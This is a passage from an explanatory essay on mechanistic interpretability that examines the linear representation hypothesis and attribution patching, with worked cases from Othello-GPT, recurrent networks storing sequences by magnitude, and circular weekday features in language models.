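# Limits of the linear representation hypothesis and of linearised attribution in transformers

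## What linear features are and how attribution patching works

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's outputs by working out the computation inside it. In a language model, this means studying the activations, the many numbers the model computes for each piece of text. Researchers often make two simplifying assumptions. The first, the linear representation hypothesis (LRH), is that a model stores each concept (a language, a sentiment, a person's name) as a fixed direction in the space of activations. The second is that the rest of the model responds linearly to a change in one part, which lets researchers estimate that part's contribution to an output from a single gradient. Attribution patching is the best-known method that uses this second assumption. Although both assumptions are called "linear", either can hold in a model where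 the other fails.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes what happens next as a running sum. Each token position has one vector, called the residual stream, and every layer computes something from it and adds the result back. At any depth, the residual stream therefore equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. It contains hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

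Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. A head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each token so far, takes the dot product of the query with every key, and passes the results through a softmax, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one. It uses those weights to average a third set of vectors, the values, and adds a linear function of the average to the residual stream at the current position. The MLP maps the residual stream to a larger number of neurons, typically four times the stream's dimension, applies a non-linear function to each neuron, and maps the result back. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the residual stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, with higher scores for more probable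 next tokens.

Most of this arithmetic is linear. The exceptions are the softmax, the multiplications inside attention, the non-linear function in the MLP, and layer normalisation, which rescales each layer's input from the residual stream. Any error in attribution patching must come from one of these.

### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents internally. The idea that features are directions goes back to word embeddings, where researchers found that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the idea the form that most people now cite. Suppose features 1, 2 and so on are present with strengths x₁, x₂, … and each has its own direction W₁, W₂, …. The activation is then

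activation = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

Only this last step has to be linear. Whether a sentence is sarcastic may be a very complicated function of its words, but the hypothesis concerns how the model stores the answer. The paper also concedes that whether the hypothesis holds depends on what one counts as a feature, so its defenders can answer a reported counterexample by disputing what counts.

There are decent reasons to expect networks to represent features as directions. Most of a network's computation consists of linear maps, and a neuron in the next layer can read a direction with one dot product, whereas a non-linear code would take further layers to decode.

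A space of d dimensions can hold at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. In *Toy Models*, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important and gave each its own axis. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. They call storing more features than there are dimensions superposition, and it causes interference. In a regular pentagon, a feature of strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 along the directions of its two neighbours. A network can tolerate this if features are rare, because two of them seldom occur together and a non-linear function can set small values to zero.

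Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the hypothesis into two parts. Linear representation is the equation above. Linear accessibility also requires that a dot product with some fixed vector recover each feature's strength to within a small error. This vector can differ from the one the model adds for that feature. Suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) to the activation and "happy" adds (0.6, 0.8), which is far from perpendicular to (1, 0). A dot product with (1, −0.75) still gives the strength of "cat" exactly, because that vector is perpendicular to the "happy" direction. Likewise, a dot product with (0, 1.25) gives the strength of "happy" exactly.

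Making features linearly accessible takes more neurons, though. If at most k out of m features are active at once, on the order of k log(m/k) neurons are enough for a non-linear decoder. Garg and colleagues proved that a linear decoder needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k), and that on the order of k² log m is enough. Doubling the number of simultaneously active features therefore roughly doubles the number of neurons needed for non-linear decoding and nearly quadruples it for linear decoding. In both cases the number of features can still grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so superposition remains possible under the stricter reading of the hypothesis.

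### Probes, autoencoders and what they establish

The usual test for a linear feature is a linear probe. A researcher collects activations from many texts, labels each text for a property, and fits a linear classifier or regression that predicts the label from the activation. A probe can therefore find only properties that somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Anthropic used one to find a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and turning that direction up pushed the model's answers towards the bridge. An SAE of this kind can return only directions, so finding many of them cannot show that the model uses nothing else.

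Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 447 papers from 2025 that used the phrase, against five in total up to the end of 2022. Many of them assumed the hypothesis to justify a probe, an SAE or a steering vector (a direction that a researcher adds to the activations to change the model's behaviour). Lee and colleagues attribute some of the confusion in this literature to mixing two claims. The first, about formation, is that some linear function of a given layer's activations predicts the feature on a given dataset with an average error below a set tolerance. The second, about use, is that the model's output depends on the stored value, which a researcher has to test by changing that value and checking that the output changes to match. A probe could find the information that a text is in French in a layer even if no later layer uses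 it.

Probes can also mislead on the first claim alone. A sufficiently powerful probe can learn the task itself, in which case its accuracy is weak evidence about the model. When a linear probe fails, the information may be missing or may just be encoded non-linearly. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by White and others in which a non-linear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

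Lewis Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished a weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, on which some or many features are directions, from a strong form, on which all or the vast majority are. Smith considers the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative, since a long list of features that are directions is little evidence about the features nobody has found. He also doubts that a model must explicitly store all of its knowledge. For example, a network might move chess knights correctly using various circuits and heuristics, without a feature for the rule.

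If "all" in the strong form means every feature, one counterexample refutes it. If it means "the vast majority", refuting it would take an inventory of a model's features, which nobody has. The weak form is even harder to refute, because its defender can always reply that the counterexample was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues would drop the general question and ask only about one feature, at one place in one model, on one dataset. That seems right, though the question is narrower than the hypothesis's name suggests.

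### One direction, a small subspace, or neither

Chris Olah, a co-author of *Toy Models*, acknowledged in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the 2022 definition had conflated two ideas. One was that every feature is one-dimensional, and the other was that features are linear in the mathematical sense, meaning they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. Separating these ideas gives three different claims one might make about a feature.

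In the simplest case the feature is one direction, and its strength is the distance along a single line.

A feature might instead fill a small linear subspace of two or more dimensions. For example, a model could place the days of the week around a circle, and would need two numbers to specify the day. It takes a further test, for irreducibility, to tell whether those two numbers are one feature or two ordinary ones. Other features can still be added to the circle, and a linear projection still isolates the plane that contains it. Olah regards this as a mild departure and thinks most interpretability work could adapt to it with little change.

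The serious departure is a feature with no separate subspace at all. An appendix to *Toy Models* shows what this could look like, by packing two numbers x and y, each between 0 and 1, into a single number t:

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y) / Z

Z is a whole number and the brackets mean rounding down. With Z = 10, x = 0.37 and y = 0.62, t is 0.362. The first decimal digit holds a coarse version of x and the remaining digits hold y. No projection can separate x and y, because t has only one dimension. A linear function of t gives x to within a tenth, but it is nearly useless for estimating y, because y runs through its whole range ten times as t goes from 0 to 1.

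Elhage and colleagues doubted that models do much of this. Later layers would have to unpack the numbers before computing with them, and gradient descent might struggle to learn the steep functions that packing and unpacking require. They presented this as a suspicion and asked for experiments. Two years later, Olah wrote that if the suspicion turned out to be wrong on a large scale, it would be "back to the drawing board".

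### Activation patching

Knowing what an activation contains does not show which parts of a model produce a given answer. The standard test for that is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. The usual example is indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing a sentence with the name that appears only once. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda works through this example in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from OpenAI. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the right completion is "Mary". The corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right completion. Nanda's metric is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", which should be high on the clean prompt and low on the corrupted one.

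The procedure is short:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save every activation.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of a single attention head, with the saved value.
3. Let the rest of the run proceed as normal and record the metric.
4. Repeat for every activation of interest.

If overwriting one head moves the metric most of the way from its corrupted value to its clean value, that head carries much of the information about who should get the bag. Nanda also patched the entire residual stream, one layer and position at a time. The patch worked at the second mention of the subject in early layers and at the final word in late layers. The switch happened fairly sharply around layers 7 and 8, where the model moves the information from the second mention to the final word.

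Both prompts are English sentences that call for a name, so a component that detects English gives much the same output on each, and patching it has almost no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that a patching result therefore always depends on the choice of prompts. A corrupted prompt with three different names would also reveal the components that detect a repeated name, which the John and Mary pair does not reveal.

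Denoising copies clean activations into the corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run to test whether the activations they replace are necessary to maintain it. The two methods can give quite different results. If a component C fires only when A and B both carry the clean signal, denoising A alone does not restore the behaviour, but noising A alone breaks it. If C needs only one of the two, denoising either one restores the behaviour, and noising either one has no effect because the other still carries the clean signal. GPT-2 Small has backup heads that behave somewhat like this second circuit, and they make the heads they back up look less important under noising.

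### Attribution patching

Every patch requires a forward pass, which is a full run of the model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, which makes patching them one by one infeasible. Nanda's alternative is to use a slope to estimate the effect of each patch instead of rerunning the model.

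Hold the prompt fixed and treat the metric M as a function of one activation. Let a be its value in the run that receives the patch, a′ its value in the other run, and δ = a′ − a the difference. The exact effect of the patch is M(a′) − M(a), and a Taylor expansion around a gives

M(a′) − M(a) = δ · ∇M(a) + ½ δᵀHδ + …

The gradient ∇M(a) is the rate at which the metric changes as each number in the activation moves. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes along the way. Attribution patching keeps the first term and drops the rest:

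score = (a′ − a) · ∇M(a)

Scoring every component on one prompt pair takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The forward passes, one on each prompt, supply every a and every a′. The backward pass supplies the gradient for every activation in the model, since backpropagation works through all of them from the output to the input. Each score then takes only a subtraction, a multiplication and a sum. For GPT-2 XL, with 1,200 heads and a prompt of 100 tokens, Nanda estimated that this takes about 30,000 times less computation than patching each head at each position.

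The gradient comes from the corrupted run in denoising and from the clean run in noising, so the two directions can give different scores for the same component. Kramár and colleagues use noising and take absolute values before averaging over many prompt pairs, so that positive and negative estimates do not cancel. Edge attribution patching applies the same product of difference and gradient to the connection between two components.

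An attention layer's attribution score is the sum of its heads' scores, but exact patching effects need not add up this way. On the IOI task, Nanda found that the scores matched exact patching well for individual heads and most layer outputs, but poorly for the full residual stream and the first MLP. This fits the derivation, because a first-order expansion is accurate for small changes and replacing the whole residual stream is a large one.

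Nanda therefore recommends using attribution patching to screen components and exact patching to check those that score highest. This check catches false positives but not components that wrongly score near zero, so false negatives do more harm. They also carry over into methods built on attribution patching, which *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes as a standard building block of automated circuit discovery and large-scale circuit tracing.

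### Why the two assumptions are independent

Suppose an activation is h = xu + yv, where u and v are perpendicular unit vectors. Both features are directions, and probes along u and v recover x and y exactly. Suppose also that the rest of the model multiplies x by y, so that M = xy. This is plausible because attention multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values.

Let the activation h be (x, y) and the metric be xy, with x and y both 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run. Denoising h raises the metric from 0 to 1. The gradient of xy is (y, x), which is (0, 0) at the corrupted point, so the attribution score is zero even though h determines the entire output. In the noising direction, the gradient is (1, 1) and the step is (−1, −1), so the estimated effect is −2, while the true effect is −1.

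| Patch | Exact effect | Attribution score | Omitted term ½ δᵀHδ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising, (0, 0) to (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Noising, (1, 1) to (0, 0) | −1 | −2 | 1 |

Zhang and Wang identify the second-order term as the leading part of the error. Here it is the entire error, because a product has no higher derivatives. The error occurs even though the features themselves are completely linear.

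If x and y come from separate heads and a researcher patches one head at a time, every score is exact, because xy is linear in x when y is fixed, and vice versa. Errors arise only when the scores are added. Noising either head alone changes the metric by −1, so the scores sum to −2, but noising both heads together changes it by only −1.

Conversely, attribution patching can be exact when a feature is not linear. Suppose an activation stores an angle θ as the point (cos θ, sin θ), so that no single direction holds θ, and the metric is the linear function M = h₁ + 2h₂. Turning θ from 0 to 90 degrees takes h from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and the metric from 1 to 2. The gradient is (1, 2) everywhere and the step is (−1, 1), so the score is 1, which equals the true change in the metric. Even the packed number t would get exact scores if the rest of the model only tripled it. The accuracy of attribution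 patching depends on how the metric responds between a and a′, not on how the activation encodes its contents. Exact patching needs even fewer assumptions, because it copies the whole vector and reruns the model. As Nanda observes, it should work even in a model that has no linear representations.

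## Board positions in Othello-GPT and token sequences in recurrent networks

When a linear probe fails, the model may store the feature non-linearly, or the researcher may have probed for the wrong feature. In Othello-GPT, a small transformer that predicts moves in a board game, linear probes for black and white discs did badly, but later linear probes for "my discs" and "your discs" worked almost perfectly. In small recurrent networks that memorise a sequence of tokens, every linear test failed. The representation that did fit encodes a token's position in the sequence by the magnitude of a vector, not its direction.

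### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players, one with black discs and one with white, take turns placing a disc on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between two of the player's own, and trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an 8-layer transformer on 20 million random legal games, each written as a list of squares such as A4 or H6. The model received neither the board nor the rules, and learned only to predict the next move. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. When they chose one of the four possible opening moves and left every game that began with it out of the training data, the error rate rose only to 0.02%, so memorised games cannot explain the result.

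Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than the 27 to 29% error on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%. To test whether the model used this information, they adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe classified a square as holding a disc of the other colour, and the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. They concluded that the model represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

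Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same trained model but changed the labels, calling black discs "mine" and white discs "yours" on Black's turns and swapping the two on White's. Linear probes for black, white and empty scored between 62% and 75%, depending on the layer. Those for mine, yours and empty scored between 91% and 99.6%, and the best of them slightly outperformed the best non-linear colour probe. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly identical figures and shows that the linear probe works even on a one-layer version of the model.

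The labels matter because a disc's colour depends on both whether it belongs to the current player and whose turn it is. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the current player and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let p be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. A disc is black exactly when m × p = +1. If the model stores m along a direction, a linear probe can read "mine" directly. A linear probe for "black" would need the product of m and p, which no weighted sum of the two can give. The black cases, (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), are at opposite corners of a square and the white cases are at the other two, so no straight line separates black from white. The non-linear probe succeeded because its hidden layer can compute the product.

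The 75% ceiling fits this account. About 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that could tell which squares were occupied but had to guess the colour at random would score about 53 + 47/2, or 76.5%. The account also implies that a linear probe for black discs would have worked if the researchers had trained and tested it only on positions with Black to move, because "black" and "mine" then refer to the same discs.

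There are reasons to prefer the new labels besides the fact that they make the feature linear. Without such reasons, relabelling a feature until it becomes linear could be seen as cheating. Othello's rules treat the two colours symmetrically, so a model that predicts legal moves needs to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's but does not also need their colour. In addition, some of the model's attention heads attend only to the current player's earlier moves, and others only to the opponent's.

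The best evidence comes from editing the model's activations. Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc in the model's representation of the board by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream at each layer, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 test cases, the unedited model made 2.72 errors on average. The gradient-based edits of Li and colleagues reduced this to 0.12, and the vector additions reduced it to 0.10. When the edit erased a disc instead, the vector additions averaged 0.02 errors and the gradient-based edits 0.11.

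Othello-GPT probably doesn't rely only on its representation of the board to find legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves can often be read from an earlier layer than the complete board can. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler circuits may be enough when few squares remain empty. But editing the board representation still works in these late positions, cutting the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

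Nanda and colleagues also doubt that there is a neutral list of features to test. They imagine a model of physics in which one neuron represents the squared distance between two objects. Gravity depends on the squared distance, so this may be a more natural quantity for the model to represent than distance itself, but someone looking for distance would call the representation non-linear.

### A code that uses size to mark position

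A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps a single vector, its state, which it updates at each step. Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, studied a common type called the gated recurrent unit (GRU). Its update is

new state = (1 − z) × old state + z × candidate

where the network computes the candidate from the new token and the old state, and the gate z holds a number between 0 and 1 for each dimension. A gate near 1 overwrites that dimension and a gate near 0 leaves it alone.

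The networks had to read up to nine random symbols from an alphabet of 30 and then repeat them in order. The state at the end of the input had to hold all the information needed for the repetition. During the repetition, each network received the symbol it had just produced as its next input. Networks with 48 dimensions repeated 95% of test sequences without a mistake, those with 64 repeated 97%, and larger ones were essentially perfect.

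In the smallest networks, Csordás and colleagues found what they call an onion representation. Each symbol has the same direction in the state wherever it occurs in the sequence, and the length of the vector along that direction gives the symbol's position. These networks don't use a separate subspace for each position, as one would first guess.

A version with four symbols in two dimensions shows how this works. Let A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (−1, 0) and D = (0, −1), and shrink each successive symbol by a factor of 0.4, the factor that Csordás and colleagues used in a toy model of their own. The sequence B, A, C becomes

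1 × B + 0.4 × A + 0.16 × C = (0.24, 1)

To decode it, take the symbol with the largest dot product with the state, output it, subtract it at its scale, and repeat:

| State | Best match | Dot product | Subtract |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.24, 1) | B | 1.00 | 1 × B |
| (0.24, 0) | A | 0.24 | 0.4 × A |
| (−0.16, 0) | C | 0.16 | 0.16 × C |

The largest remaining symbol always dominates the sum, because all the later ones add up to only about 0.67 of its size (0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + …). Storing the same symbols in three separate subspaces would take six dimensions.

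This is close to the packed number in the appendix to *Toy Models of Superposition*. Elhage and colleagues doubted that networks would learn such codes, partly because of the computation needed to unpack them. But a GRU with feedback unpacks one symbol per step, so it only has to pick the strongest symbol and subtract it.

### How Csordás and colleagues tested it

The researchers first tested the hypothesis that each position has its own linear subspace. They learned a rotation of the state that assigned each dimension to at most one position. Suppose the target is "b d a c". One input has the right symbols in second and fourth place and random symbols elsewhere, and another has the right symbols in first and third place. The researchers copied the dimensions for the first and third positions from the second input's state into the first input's state, then let the network repeat the sequence.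 If the hypothesis holds, the output is exactly "b d a c". They also tried a variant in which each subspace holds a pair of neighbouring symbols.

For the layered code, they learned one vector E for each symbol and a scale s = gγʲ + βj + b for each position j. To replace a symbol, they added s × (E[new] − E[old]) to the state. In the toy example, changing the middle symbol from A to D adds 0.4 × (−1, −1) to the state, giving (−0.16, 0.6), which decodes to B, D, C.

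These are the percentages of edits that produced the intended sequence, by the number of dimensions in the network:

| Edit | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per symbol | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| One subspace per pair | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Layered code | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

Linear edits fail completely in the two smallest networks, where layered edits mostly succeed. When the researchers fixed γ and β at 1, which kept the scale from shrinking exponentially with position, the success rate in the 64-dimensional networks fell from 87% to 21%.

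On the 64-dimensional recurrent networks, a linear probe recovered 1% of sequences. A probe with a hidden layer, the type that had decoded the board in Othello-GPT, recovered 4%. A probe that decoded and removed one symbol at a time recovered 97%.

The methods used to search for linear subspaces can find linear codes in networks this small when such codes exist. Csordás and colleagues checked this by training networks of the same size without the feedback, so that they received blank tokens while repeating the sequence. At 64 dimensions these networks also solved the task. Edits to pairs succeeded 95% of the time, and a linear probe recovered 89% of sequences.

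However, the bottom row of the table shows that layered edits also work on the largest networks, which demonstrably have a separate subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues think this is because the gates in every network close in order as the sequence proceeds, which can be approximated by scales that shrink at different rates in different dimensions. So a successful edit does not prove that the network uses the code the edit is based on. The case for a layered code in the small networks depends on linear edits failing as well as layered edits succeeding.

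The behaviour of the gates is further evidence. In the 64-dimensional network, they close gradually and together, making the representation of each new symbol smaller than the last. In the 1,024-dimensional network, the gates for different dimensions close sharply at different times, each preserving its own part of the sequence.

Csordás and colleagues explain the layered code mainly by lack of space. With 30 symbols and nine positions, a separate direction for every combination requires 270 directions, while the layered code needs only 30. But the 64-dimensional networks without feedback learned a linear code, so lack of space cannot be the whole reason. A network with feedback can easily remove one symbol per step, and training seems to have led to that solution even though a linear code would have fit.

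### Do transformers do this?

These are tiny recurrent networks trained on an artificial task, not transformers, and even among the GRUs, the larger ones do not need a layered code. The code also suits only recall in a fixed order, since four other symbols must be removed before the fifth can be read. A transformer has less need for such a code because its attention heads can read from any earlier token, so it does not have to compress a whole sequence into one vector.

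Csordás and colleagues reply that large language models may face similar pressure to compress, because they track an enormous number of features in a comparatively small residual stream. They did not test this. *Order by Scale* reports evidence that relative magnitude can encode ordered relations in a controlled transformer with attention layers and no MLPs. This makes it hard to argue that such codes need recurrence, but it does not show that full language models use them.

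The GRU result seems to be a sound counterexample to the strong form of the hypothesis. It provides little evidence about how often large transformers do the same thing, and I would not expect it to be common where attention can retrieve the original tokens.

### Storing linearly and reading linearly

The layered code illustrates why Garg and colleagues separate linear representation from linear accessibility. If "A in first place" and "A in second place" are treated as two features, the toy state is a sum of feature vectors, (1, 0) for the first and (0.4, 0) for the second, as linear representation requires. A linear probe for "A in first place" would need a dot product near 1 with (1, 0) and near 0 with (0.4, 0). But any probe's dot product with (0.4, 0) is 0.4 times its dot product with (1, 0), so no linear probe can read these features from the toy code, even though it represents them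 linearly. Linear probes also failed on the trained GRUs, where the vectors are not exactly parallel because the scale varies between dimensions.

Linear probes can read features even when the features' vectors all point in almost the same direction. Garg and colleagues constructed sets of such features, in which each vector is the sum of a large shared component and a small distinctive one, and each probe is nearly perpendicular to the shared component. The feature vectors don't have to be perpendicular to one another, as long as each feature's probe is nearly perpendicular to the vectors of all the other features.

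If at most k of m features are active at once, the number of neurons needed to read them linearly still grows roughly with k² instead of k, as described earlier. The k² comes from interference between features. To keep the total error below ε, each active feature may disturb a probe by at most about ε/k. Random unit vectors in d dimensions typically have dot products of about 1/√d, so d has to grow with (k/ε)², with an additional factor of log m to cover the worst case among all the pairs.

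To show that no other arrangement does much better, Garg and colleagues consider a matrix of dot products, with a row for each probe and a column for each feature vector. The diagonal entries must be close to 1. Because the vectors have d dimensions, the matrix has rank at most d, and a theorem by Noga Alon implies that with a rank this low, the off-diagonal entries cannot all be small. They apply this to every sufficiently large subset of features and use a result from graph theory to find one probe whose dot products with at least 2k other feature vectors are larger than ε/k in absolute value. At least k of these dot products have the same sign, so an input that activates those k features raises the probe's error above ε.

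A non-linear decoder is not bound by this limit because it can search for a small set of features that explains the whole activation, without measuring each feature separately. The GRU's peeling is loosely similar, since it removes each symbol it has identified before identifying the next. However, adding a bias and a standard non-linear function to each linear probe does not avoid the limit. Garg and colleagues proved that the same lower bound applies to features that are simply present or absent, even if the probe's output only has to fall on the correct side of a threshold. They leave open how much a layered code can hold.

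### What a test has to specify

Under the definition that Lee and colleagues propose, one layer of one model represents a feature linearly on a given dataset if a linear function of the activations predicts the feature to within a set error. With a tolerance of 5%, this gives the following verdicts on the two cases:

| Model and location | Feature | Error | Linear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT, best layer | Black, white, empty | 25% | No |
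| Othello-GPT, best layer | Mine, yours, empty | 0.4% | Yes |
| Othello-GPT, earliest layer probed | Mine, yours, empty | 9.1% | No |
| GRU, 64 dimensions, end of input | Whole sequence | 99% | No |
| GRU, 1,024 dimensions, end of input | Whole sequence | 1% | Yes |

Changing the feature, the layer or the model reverses the result, and restricting the Othello data to Black's turns would reverse the result in the first row. The survey gives similar examples from language. GloVe word embeddings solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one. In the language models GPT-J and OLMo 7B, a linear map takes countries to their capitals, but researchers found no such map from companies to their chief executives. The difference seems to be related to how often the pairs occur together in the training data.

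The main theoretical arguments that training produces linear features apply only to the last layer, but experiments usually find the clearest linear features in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues regard this mismatch as unexplained. It is a particular problem for papers that cite the linear representation hypothesis to justify a method.

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue that a claim about linear representation must also specify which representations count as the same. Two models might hold the same information in different coordinates. A "group action" is a set of allowed changes of coordinates, together with their effects on the objects of study. The most permissive set they consider is the affine maps, which allow any invertible linear map plus a shift. These maps preserve whether a linear probe with a bias can read a feature,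 but not angles or lengths. Rotations combined with uniform scaling also preserve angles, and rotations without scaling preserve lengths too.

An attention head uses its queries and keys only through their dot products, so doubling the first coordinate of every key and halving the first coordinate of every query leaves the model's outputs unchanged. But the keys (1, 1) and (1, −1), which were perpendicular, become (2, 1) and (2, −1), with a cosine similarity of 0.6. The function a model computes therefore does not determine the angle between its keys. Many current models encode positions by rotating queries and keys, which restricts such changes but does not rule them out. Yao and colleagues point to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. It could discard different tokens under two sets of weights that compute the same function.

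Rescaling the activations also changes probes and steering vectors differently. If a steering vector and a probe both equal (1, 1), doubling the first coordinate of the activations turns the vector into (2, 1) and the probe into (0.5, 1). Their dot product is still 2, but they no longer point the same way, so calling both of them "the direction" for a feature assumes a particular geometry. Yao and colleagues find a related mistake in work on how models refuse harmful requests. The researchers in that work added a vector to the activations, which has an effect that depends on the vector's length, and also removed its direction from them, which does not depend on length. They then reported both results as evidence for a single refusal direction.

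Yao and colleagues accept the natural objection that a trained model has one particular set of weights and that the angles in it are facts about that model. But they say that anyone who wants to generalise from those angles must show that they are stable across training runs.

Affine changes of coordinates do not affect the accuracy of linear probes on Othello-GPT, which stays at 75% for a piece's colour and 99% for whether it is "mine" or "yours". Nanda and colleagues reached the higher accuracy by probing for a different feature. The layered code in the GRUs also stays non-linear under every affine map. But Csordás and colleagues constructed a non-linear function, invertible up to a small error, that turns the state into a list with a separate slot for each symbol. If such functions counted as changes of coordinates, the layered code would count as linear. So would any other code that loses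 no information, and the hypothesis could not rule out any of them.

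## Days of the week stored on a circle

The best-known exception to "one feature, one direction" in full-sized language models is milder than the layered code in recurrent networks. The seven days of the week lie in calendar order around a circle, and so do the twelve months. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found these circles in GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B, and showed that moving an activation to another point on the circle changes a model's answers to calendar questions. Later experiments reproduce the circles but cast doubt on whether the gaps between the days mean anything and whether models do calendar arithmetic by moving around the circles.

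### When two dimensions make one feature

Any two ordinary features fill a plane when plotted against each other, so a two-dimensional plot is weak evidence of a single two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts, a and b, that are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), or shows it to be a mixture. Their example of independence is latitude and longitude, which are both present whenever the text names a place, though knowing one is little help in guessing the other. In a mixture, some of the points lie on a lower-dimensional slice, such as a line, and the rest lie elsewhere. Dog breeds are a mixture if each breed has a separate direction. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it in either way.

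Real activations never meet these conditions exactly, so the researchers use two scores. The separability index is

S = min I(a; b)

where I is the mutual information between the two parts (how many bits one part reveals about the other) and the minimum is over all rotations. A value near zero means that some rotation makes the parts independent. The ε-mixture index is the largest share of points that fits inside a thin straight band:

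M = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

Here f is the feature's value, v and c set the direction and position of the band, and ε is 0.1. The band therefore extends to either side of its centre line by a tenth of the points' typical distance from that line. An irreducible feature should have a high S and a low M.

The weekday cluster in GPT-2 scored 0.95 bits and 0.475 on the two indices. Seven equally common points at the corners of a regular heptagon would score about 1.95 bits and 0.29, the second figure being two-sevenths because a straight line can pass through only two of the points. The real cluster falls well short of that, with almost half its points in one thin band, probably because the radius varies with the strength of the feature. This makes the full shape more like a cone than a circle and crowds weak points near the centre. Neither index has a cut-off, and Engels and colleagues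 claim only that the cluster scores better than typical ones.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds a circle

Although an SAE returns single directions, grouping them by similarity should help find circles. An SAE could reconstruct every point on a circle from two directions, but nearly every point would need both, and training penalises each direction used. Learning many directions spaced around the circle reduces this penalty, because only the few nearest to a given point have to be active. When Engels and colleagues trained small SAEs on an artificial circle, the sparsity penalty fell from 1.93 with two directions to about 1.27 with ten. Neighbouring directions are similar, so the grouping should put all the circle's directions in one cluster.

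The researchers sorted about 25,000 SAE directions from layer 7 of GPT-2 Small into 1,000 clusters. For each cluster, they rebuilt the activations from its directions alone and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. They then averaged the indices S and M over several planes. They had already found three circles, for days, months and the years of the twentieth century, by looking at plots of about 500 clusters. The clusters containing these circles ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 by S × (1 − M). Another way of combining the indices ranked them 8th, 105th and 12th.

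The indices narrow the search, but a person still has to recognise the result. In Mistral 7B, the researchers looked through about 2,000 clusters and again found only the days and months. They don't know whether they failed to interpret other multi-dimensional features, whether the clustering missed them, or whether there are few to find. If there are few, the circles refute the claim that all features are single directions, but not the weaker claim that "the vast majority" are.

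### Moving the model to another day

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". A short sentence before each one introduced the calendar maths. Seven days and seven durations give 49 weekday prompts, and twelve months and twelve durations give 144 month prompts. The table shows how many prompts each model answered correctly.

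| Model | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Random guessing would get about 7 and 12 right, so GPT-2 has the circles without the skill. The researchers ran the causal test on the other two models:

1. Collect the activations at the day's token across all the prompts and keep their five main principal components.
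2. Number the days α = 0 to 6, and fit a linear map from the five components to the point (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7). This map is the circular probe.
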